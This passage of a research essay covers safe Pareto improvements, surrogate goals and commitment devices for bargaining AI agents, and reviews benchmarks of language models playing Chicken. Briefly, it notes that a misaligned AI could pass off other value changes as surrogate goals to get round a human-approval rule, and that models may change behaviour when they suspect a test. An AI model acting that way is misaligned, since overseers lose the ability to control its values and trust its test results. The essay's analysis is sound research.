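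The difference matters for developers, who make many decisions before any bargaining starts. A developer who knows its AI will have a surrogate goal may choose tougher bargaining policies, because the developer has little to fear from threats. An agent that already has the surrogate goal would choose more carefully, because it cares about what happens to the new target. DiGiovanni therefore thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

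### A guaranteed minimum

Even if nobody becomes bolder, two agents may want to replace a crash with different results. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for program games. Their simplest renegotiation program contains a default program and a rule that maps bad outcomes to better ones. It works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default program.
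2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both rules replace that outcome with the same better one, it plays its part in the better outcome. Otherwise it takes the action that its default program would have taken.

This program requires both principals to choose the same replacement in advance. The improved version lets each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both principals. If they don't overlap, the default outcome stands. The principals don't need to bargain over the selection rule, because each can get the same results under any such rule by adjusting its program's set.

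In the running example, suppose both default programs go straight, which would give each player -10. Player 1's program accepts any outcome that gives player 2 exactly -1 and player 1 at least -1. Player 2's program does the same with the roles reversed. The only outcome both programs accept is -1 each, so the players get that instead of -10. If player 2's program had also accepted player 1 winning, both programs would have accepted that outcome, and the selection rule would have picked it because it is better for player 1 and no worse for player 2. Player 1 therefore gives up nothing by offering the milder failure.

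The payoff of -1 is the lowest a player gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the pair of these lowest payoffs, one for each player, the Pareto meet minimum. They prove that, under their assumptions, a principal can replace any program that might leave someone below this minimum with one that offers it, without expecting to do worse. If every principal does this, nobody gets less than the minimum. They also show that the guarantee can't be made stronger in general, because there are always beliefs under which the players fail to improve on it.

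If an agent offered its rival more than the minimum, the rival could refuse the agent's favourite outcome in order to get the better offer. The minimum gives the rival no more than it would get by conceding completely, so the rival has no such reason to refuse.

This argument assumes each principal is certain that other programs won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, and that adding the minimum to its set won't lead others to withdraw outcomes it likes. An objection in DiGiovanni's agenda is that a rival might respond to a crude signal, such as whether an agent uses SPIs at all, and bargain harder against every agent that does. The proof also shows only that a principal does no worse by its own estimate, so DiGiovanni and colleagues have to assume that an indifferent principal will choose the more accommodating program.

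The principals also submit their programs independently, so neither can see the other's before choosing. Participation independence then holds automatically, but both principals could still write bolder default programs because they expect failure to be mild. DiGiovanni reports that, according to unpublished work, the core argument doesn't seem to need simultaneous choices, though this needs more checking. He also thinks the improved program needs a correction, because it offers the minimum even to a rival that has become more aggressive. Making the offer conditional appears to solve this, but he hasn't yet confirmed that formally.

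### Commitments that others can check afterwards

Reading another agent's code, or confirming that it has artificial payoffs, requires a lot of transparency and may be impossible if people make the decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, instead studied promises that others can check by watching what the players eventually do. Courts or the players' concern for their reputations could enforce such promises.

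Players can promise not to use certain actions. If they can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they can also promise to let their final actions depend on it. Another option is a "token game", in which the players first commit to respond to each possible pair of symbolic actions with particular real actions, or with a lottery over them. Each player then privately writes down a symbolic action, and they reveal their choices together.

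In the paper's example, two countries dispute part of a newly navigable seaway. If one claims it with its navy and the other only by announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. Two announcements lead to joint control, worth 2 each, and two navies lead to a war worth -10 each. The countries also have other options that are unattractive individually but valuable in a coordinated lottery. With these, they can build a token game in which a payoff of v becomes 0.6v + 2. The winner still gets 5, but the loser gets 2 instead of 0, and joint control is worth 3.2 each. The formula also changes the war payoff to -4, although the paper's table lists -5.5. With -4, the formula only rescales the payoffs, so the countries' incentives stay the same and no one has to inspect their motives.

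A token game can't make the crash less harmful in the running example. The two outcomes with a single winner already have the highest possible total, so a token game would have to leave their payoffs of +1 and -1 unchanged. A rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged must leave all of them unchanged, including the -10. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) studied two extensions, which let players destroy some of their own payoff or pay each other, but neither helps here. Two agents can therefore make the crash less harmful without changing the other outcomes only if something else keeps their behaviour the same, such as artificial payoffs or a verified default.

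The players could also sell an outside party a financial contract tied to the result of the token game, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld proposed in 2026. Suppose each agent in noisy Chicken sells a contract that pays the buyer 10 if both symbols are "straight". When that happens, both agents swerve in the actual game. Otherwise, they take the actions the symbols represent. If the buyer expects both symbols to be "straight" in 25% of plays, a fair price is 2.5 per agent. Every token outcome is then worth 2.5 more to each agent than its counterpart in the original game, so the incentives are unchanged. The agents never crash, and each averages 0 instead of -2.5.

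This works only if money can compensate the agents for what is at stake. The buyer must also trust its estimate of how often the symbols will clash, which is hard if the agents know more about that than the buyer does. If the buyer expected clashes in only 1% of plays, each agent would receive 0.1.

### What could prevent agents from using them

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. Disagreement over which SPI to use is still a danger when the assumptions behind the guaranteed minimum don't hold. Agents might also commit too early to policies that rule out an SPI, for example by handing control to a successor that always makes the same demand and never renegotiates.

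Developers could rule SPIs out by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a rule that an AI may never change its values without human approval. The rule is meant to prevent misalignment, but if a war between AIs wiped out humanity, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI has no way of consulting people. The exception would need careful wording, since a misaligned AI could try to pass off other value changes as surrogate goals.

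Verification is also difficult. Before taking part, an agent wants to know that its rival would have made the same demands if the agent had refused. It can't learn this from the rival's behaviour, because the refusal never happened. In program games, the agent can check by reading the rival's code, but inspecting a large neural network may not provide the answer. Surrogate goals might avoid the difficulty if the rival had handed all bargaining to a successor, because others would then need to check only the change to the successor's goal.

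Oesterheld has raised a more basic question about the reasons for using SPIs. An SPI in his original sense improves on a particular default, so showing that everyone prefers it to that default doesn't show that everyone prefers it to every other policy the principals could choose. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close this gap by starting from any program that a principal might want to use.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* describes early work on these problems, including a brief report evaluating whether AI models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. According to the update, a staff shortage is limiting progress.

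### What the agents still have to agree on

When Clifton proposed collaborative game specification in 2021, he wrote that SPIs seem to need a shared explicit model of the game. The 2026 agenda stresses that they don't require agents to agree on what is fair. Clifton was writing about agreement on the facts of the game, such as which outcomes are possible and what they are worth to each side, while DiGiovanni is writing about agreement on how to divide whatever the agents are negotiating over. An SPI could help two agents that agree on every payoff but not on who should yield.

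Noisy Chicken suggests that Clifton's condition is stronger than necessary. The agents that improved their average from -2.5 to -0.25 still had different private models of the prize. They only had to agree on when a bargain had failed and that a result worth -1 was better than a crash. An agent that values a crash at -8 and one that values it at -12 can both accept this.

Agreement on the facts matters more when one side might not mind a crash. The driver of the reinforced car would get -0.5 from a crash, so replacing the crash with an outcome worth -1 would leave that driver worse off. An outcome worth -0.5 to each would be acceptable to both kinds of driver, but it would give an ordinary driver a stronger reason to go straight, since conceding is worth only -1. Simulated conflicts have a similar problem when the two sides trust different simulators, as in the earlier dispute over territory.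 No single simulation will satisfy both sides unless war would harm them enough to outweigh their disagreement.

DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid these cases by assuming that both players know all the payoffs. They think it should be possible to extend their results to players with private information by using Di Giovanni and Clifton's earlier work on conditional disclosure. Until someone does, the guaranteed minimum applies only to agents that already have the shared model Clifton had in mind.

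## How trained agents and language models play Chicken

The crash rates so far come from calculation and one toy simulation. Researchers have also tested AI agents in Chicken and closely related games. Three of these experiments provide useful evidence on whether separately built agents agree on who should yield, and whether language models yield at all. None of them tests noisy Chicken, because both players in each experiment have the same accurate information about the payoffs.

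### Learners with different ideas of fairness

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies principals who train their agents separately and then deploy them without coordinating. It focuses on "normative disagreement", where the agents follow different principles for choosing among outcomes that would benefit both. Its simplest example is an unequal version of Bach or Stravinsky, another name for the Battle of the Sexes. If both players choose Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

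An agent that wants the highest total payoff will choose Bach, where the total is 5 rather than 4. An agent that wants to protect the worse-off player will choose Stravinsky, where that player gets 2 rather than 1. Choosing between the two with a fair coin gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their payoffs. Stastny and colleagues concentrated on asymmetric games like this one because in a symmetric game, such as the running example, a fair coin satisfies every impartial principle.

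The agents trained in four repeated games. Two, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, have one obvious cooperative outcome. The other two are the unequal Bach or Stravinsky and an unequal coin game. In the unequal coin game, the players can collect some coins only by stepping on them together, which benefits one player more than the other. Each player can also collect certain coins alone. Taking only the joint coins gives the highest combined payoff, but under a principle that favors equality, the player who gains less can sometimes take a coin of its own.

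Some of the agents used LOLA, a method in which each learner accounts for how its own changes will affect what the other learns. Others used a version of tit-for-tat. They learned one policy that maximised a chosen measure of the players' joint welfare and another that punished the other player by minimising its rewards. They switched to the punishing policy when they detected that the other player had stopped cooperating.

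In the two games with one obvious cooperative outcome, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two unequal games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together when both pursued the same measure of welfare, and much worse when they pursued different ones. LOLA has no explicit measure of welfare, but its training runs still settled on different outcomes. Each agent did well with its training partner but failed with agents from other runs.

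The table shows the tit-for-tat agents' scores in the unequal coin game. A score of 0 means complete failure, and 1 means the best possible result by at least one of the two measures. "Equality" is the total minus a penalty for unequal rewards.

| Player 1's measure | Player 2 uses total | Player 2 uses equality | Player 2 accepts either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
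| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two agents with different measures scored 0.12 with the measures assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped. This is probably because each agent followed the principle that favoured itself in the first case and the one that favoured its partner in the second.

A calculation for Chicken gives the same pattern. Suppose winning is worth 2 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, and both agents estimate these payoffs correctly. If an agent's goal is to maximise the total payoff, it will act as if agent 1 should win every time. If its goal is equal payoffs, it will follow a weighted coin that lets agent 1 win 40% of the time, so that each agent averages 0.2. When agent 1 maximises the total and agent 2 follows the coin, agent 1 always goes straight and agent 2 does so 60% of the time, so they crash in 60% of plays. When they swap goals, agent 2 always swerves and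 they never crash.

### Agents that can change their norm

Stastny and colleagues proposed "norm-adaptive" policies, which can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. Their version gives an agent a set of acceptable welfare measures instead of one. The agent starts with one measure and picks again from the set if the other player seems to be following a different one. It punishes only behaviour that it classes as real defection, whereas the original agents sometimes punished a partner for following another impartial principle.

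In the pairing that scored 0.12, making player 2 flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making player 1 flexible raised it to 0.91. In the unequal version of Bach or Stravinsky, the two agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no measure in common.

But a flexible agent that meets an inflexible one ends up following the inflexible agent's principle. Each principal would therefore like to deploy an inflexible agent against a flexible one, but both do badly if both agents are inflexible. Choosing how flexible to make an agent has the structure of Chicken, like the choice between the default policy and always swerving.

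Stastny and colleagues also derived a limit on what inflexible agents can achieve. If each agent plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, neither can get more than it would get in the other's preferred equilibrium, since otherwise it would have a reason to deviate from that equilibrium. In the running example, the limit is -1 each, the payoff for yielding. The result can be much worse if the agents punish deviations, because each will regard the other's behaviour as a deviation. The harshest punishment in repeated Chicken is to go straight, so two such agents could crash in every round.

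These experiments are good evidence that separately trained agents can fail when paired even if neither is wrong about the payoffs, since each agent fully knew the other's rewards. They are weaker evidence of how often this would happen, because the researchers discarded training runs in which an agent meant to maximise the total had learned the equal outcome instead. Bach or Stravinsky also lacks the danger of Chicken, because the players lose the same amount whether both insist or both give way.

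Estimation error did cause one problem for the tit-for-tat agents, which had to estimate how much the other player was gaining by not cooperating. When they used long simulations, the estimates were so noisy that the agents detected defections that had not happened. The researchers solved the problem by having the agents compare rewards directly. This is a small example of noise leading to conflict, though the noise was in the agents' judgments of the other player's conduct, not in the payoffs.

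### Most language models swerve

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested 15 language models on 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI, of which 379 are games of Chicken. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios from entries in a public database of AI risks. Each scenario has two versions, one for each player, that describe the possible outcomes in about 300 words. Both versions describe the same game, and neither player has private information. Each scenario also has payoffs between -10 and 10, which the researchers used for scoring but left out of the main prompts. Each model recommends an action for one player and then, separately, for the other. It plays once and is told nothing about who the other player is.

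The table shows the results for eight of the models. The last column is what remains after subtracting the first two, so it includes both crashes and answers that the researchers couldn't interpret.

| Model | Both swerve | One goes straight | Crash or unusable answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 3% | under 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
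| Gemini 3 Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| Qwen3 30B | 36% | 27% | 37% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Average of all 15 | 77% | 13% | 10% |

Nine of the 15 models had both sides swerve in at least 90% of scenarios. The other six include several small models, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro. Unusable answers probably explain a good part of Qwen3 30B's last figure, because leaving them out raises its score across the whole benchmark from 33% to 43%. They explain much less of Qwen3 8B's last figure, since its benchmark score rises only from 48% to 51%.

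Mutual swerving best protects the worse-off player, but it isn't an equilibrium. Claude 4.5 Opus went straight on at least one side in no more than about 3% of scenarios. In the running example, a rival that always went straight against such an agent would average at least 0.67, compared with about 0 for a rival that also swerved. If most agents behave like this, a developer can gain by deploying one that goes straight more often.

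### Caution or goodwill?

The models might swerve to benefit the other side or to avoid a crash. Comparing Chicken with the Prisoner's Dilemma suggests that avoiding a crash is a large part of the reason. With DeepSeek V3.2, both sides cooperated in only 8% of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, but both swerved in 93% of the Chicken scenarios. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 18% and 95%. This fits Clifton's distinction between greed and fear, since fear favours giving way in Chicken but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

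Cobben and colleagues also removed the stories and showed the models only a table of payoffs with the actions labelled A and B. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the share of plays with the highest total payoff fell by 47 percentage points on average. For Claude 4.5 Opus, cooperation on both sides fell from 98% of scenarios to almost none. In Chicken, the share of plays with the highest total payoff rose by 2 points, both on average and for Claude 4.5 Opus. Goodwill is therefore unlikely to explain why Claude 4.5 Opus keeps swerving in Chicken, since its goodwill in the Prisoner's Dilemma disappeared with the story.

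Models again varied widely around the average. Without the story, Grok 4.1 Fast's score in Chicken rose by 38 points, so its boldness came mostly from the stories rather than the payoffs. The score of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, fell by 47 points.

The models' reasoning supports the same interpretation. Cobben and colleagues used another model to classify the reasoning of four of the tested models, and checked its labels against those of two human experts. Arguments about preventing a catastrophe were more common in Chicken than in any of the other five games.

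### What happens when models expect the other side to yield

In another experiment, Cobben and colleagues tested six models on scenarios with an added short passage describing a message, a contract or some other arrangement. In the contract version, each side reads that the other has signed a binding agreement to take a particular action, which in Chicken is usually swerving. In the message version, each side reads only that the other says it will take that action. Crashes rose from 6% of plays to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages.

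Going straight was a sensible response to the passages the models were given. The crashes happened because each model was falsely told that the other would swerve, when both were still free to go straight. A real contract would have prevented at least one of them from doing so.

This is the closest any of the three experiments comes to the hidden disagreements described earlier, where each agent wrongly expects the other to back down. It also shows that the models often swerve because they are unsure what the other side will do. A developer who saw an agent swerve in 95% of tests could not assume that it would still swerve after a rival sent it a reassuring message.

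The other arrangements were a mediator, penalties for breaking an agreement, and side payments. The mediator did best across all six games, raising the share of plays with the highest total payoff by 31 percentage points. In the prompts, a respected mediator recommends a certain action, again usually swerving in Chicken. There is no mention of a random choice between outcomes, so the prompts didn't reproduce Aumann's signal.

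The side-payment prompts offer each player substantial compensation for taking the recommended action. Across all the games, these prompts lowered the share of plays that ended in a pure equilibrium from 44% to 39%. In Chicken, such payments could change which outcomes are equilibria. If each player in the running example commits to paying the other more than 1 for swerving, neither gains by going straight against a player who swerves, and the two payments cancel out if both swerve. The prompts don't specify amounts, so the experiment can't show whether models would work this out.

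### Copies and mixed pairs

Most of these results come from a model playing against itself. In noisy Chicken, agents that made similar errors crashed less often because their rule gave them opposite roles. But in the benchmark's scenarios, the two sides have nearly identical positions, so agents that think alike tend to choose the same action. If the remainder in the table is all crashes, Qwen3 8B gave both sides the same advice in 69% of scenarios. If it had chosen independently for each side and gone straight just as often overall, the figure would have been about 51%.

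The models also rarely randomised. When the researchers ran 13 of them five times on a sample of scenarios from all six games, 92% of the results matched the most common result for that scenario. A pair of models that crashes in a given situation will therefore probably crash there again.

Cobben and colleagues estimated how different models would do together by combining answers each had already given. They could do this because no model knew who it was facing, but for the same reason the mixed pairs can't show whether models adapt to each other. In Chicken, mixing models lowered the share of plays with the highest total payoff by only 0.9 percentage points on average. The share fell by 8 points for Claude 4.5 Opus and rose by 19 for Qwen3 8B, which benefited from more cautious partners. This share doesn't measure crashes directly. In a third of the Chicken scenarios, as in the running example,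 a win for one side has the same total payoff as mutual swerving, so both count as successes.

### Repeated Chicken across developers

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including ordinary Chicken and a version with higher stakes. Both players received the same rules. The prompts described the payoffs in words, labeled the actions with arbitrary letters, and gave the number of rounds and the results of earlier ones. Most games, including both versions of Chicken, lasted ten rounds. Sixteen models played each other and themselves. The other nine, which were more advanced, played only against fixed strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move.

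On Affonso's scale of risk-taking, 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09, which suggests that going straight was rare, as it was in the scenarios of Cobben and colleagues. But the scale combines the two versions of Chicken with a signalling game and a cheap-talk game, so the overall score can't show whether higher stakes made the models swerve more often. Comparing how often they swerved at low and high stakes would distinguish Clifton's default policies from rules that respond to how bad a crash would be.

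The models differed much more in how often they cooperated. In the cooperation games, which include several forms of the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. Cooperation could also change sharply between versions, falling from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% between two versions of Google's Gemini Flash. A developer that had tested its agent against one version of a rival's model could therefore find that the next version plays quite differently.

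Several models cooperated for nine rounds and stopped in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from above 54% to zero. In repeated Chicken, an agreement to always swerve could break down in the same way, since either player could gain by going straight in the last round. Taking turns to win would avoid this problem, because each round would already be an equilibrium.

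Affonso also included a bargaining game in which each player demands a share and receives it only if the demands are compatible. When models played each other, their average demands were between 32% and 51%. Demands in this range would nearly always be compatible, unlike the two locked-in demands for 60% described earlier. However, the players were dividing a known sum that could be split evenly, which leaves little room for disagreement about what is fair.

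Affonso reports 826,990 decisions, but the results are less precise than readers might expect from that total, because each of the nine advanced models played only once against each fixed strategy in each game. The number of trials is also unclear, since the paper gives a total of 51,906 but its figures for the two parts add up to nearly 58,000.

### How far the results carry over

Stastny and colleagues trained their agents on the rewards they received, so failure affected what the agents learned. The language models in the other two experiments only answered questions about a described situation, so they lost nothing if they crashed. Cobben and colleagues asked for advice on behalf of a person or organisation, and they note that a model acting for itself, or carrying out a long task for a user, might behave differently.

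Chicken is also one of the best-known games in the literature that language models learn from. When Cobben and colleagues asked models to identify the game behind a scenario, GPT-5.1 was right 96.5% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B only 10.9%, although the scenarios avoid the vocabulary of game theory. A model that recognises Chicken may repeat the standard advice about it, which would be weak evidence of how it would act in a real dispute that no textbook describes. The researchers found signs in only nine of 2,666 samples of reasoning that a model suspected a test and changed its behaviour, but a model can recognise a game without suspecting a test.

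The largest gap is that these experiments didn't test agents with differing private models of the game. The prompts and training environments gave both sides consistent information, which Stastny and colleagues list as a limitation of their own work. Clifton's 25% figure assumes noisy estimates, so a low crash rate under these conditions isn't evidence against it. The low rate does suggest that many current language models don't follow his default policy, because two agents following it would both go straight far more often than most of these models do.

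### A small test of noisy Chicken

In a direct test, trained agents or language models would play noisy Chicken at an exact tie. Each would have its own private estimate of player 1's prize, with errors of the size Clifton used. The experimenters would vary the crash payoff and the correlation between the errors.

The table gives the crash rates predicted by three of the rules discussed earlier. Agents with "cautious cutoffs" know how large and how closely correlated the errors are, and they leave a margin near the tie.

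| Correlation of errors | Cost of a crash | Default policies | Mixed equilibrium | Cautious cutoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 25% | 1% | 1.7% |
| 0 | 100 | 25% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7% | 1% | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 7% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 1 (same reading) | 10 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 (same reading) | 100 | 0% | 0.01% | 0% |

With about 400 plays in each row, a crash rate of 25% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to tell the default policies from the other two rules when the readings differ. The last two rows are a control. If agents often crash even with the same reading, the cause is disagreement about who should yield, as in the experiments of Stastny and colleagues, rather than estimation error.

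Agent 2's choices could distinguish the mixed equilibrium from cautious cutoffs, which crash rates alone could hardly do. Under the default policies, agent 2 goes straight when its reading is below 1. With cautious cutoffs, independent errors and a crash penalty of 10, it goes straight only when its reading is below about 0.1. In the mixed equilibrium, it goes straight slightly more often as its reading rises, because agent 1 needs a higher risk of a crash to stay indifferent when the prize is larger.

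For language models, the experimenters should use an unfamiliar story, pair models from different developers, and give the same models two sets of instructions. One would present the reading as fact, and the other would explain that both readings contain errors. The difference in crash rates would measure how much the models gain by allowing for each other's uncertainty. The results of Cobben and colleagues suggest that the models will probably swerve whatever their readings, which would make crashes rare in every condition. In that case, the experimenters could learn more by adding a message that the other side intends to swerve.

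A version with trained agents would test Clifton's argument more directly. Each developer would train its agents against copies that share their readings, with the total payoff as the reward. The agents would then play another developer's agents, whose readings differ. The payoff for mutual swerving would have to be slightly below 0, because otherwise an agent rewarded with the total would have no reason to prefer a win for player 2 to mutual swerving. With that change, the agents should never crash in training, but should crash in about a quarter of plays against the other developer's agents.
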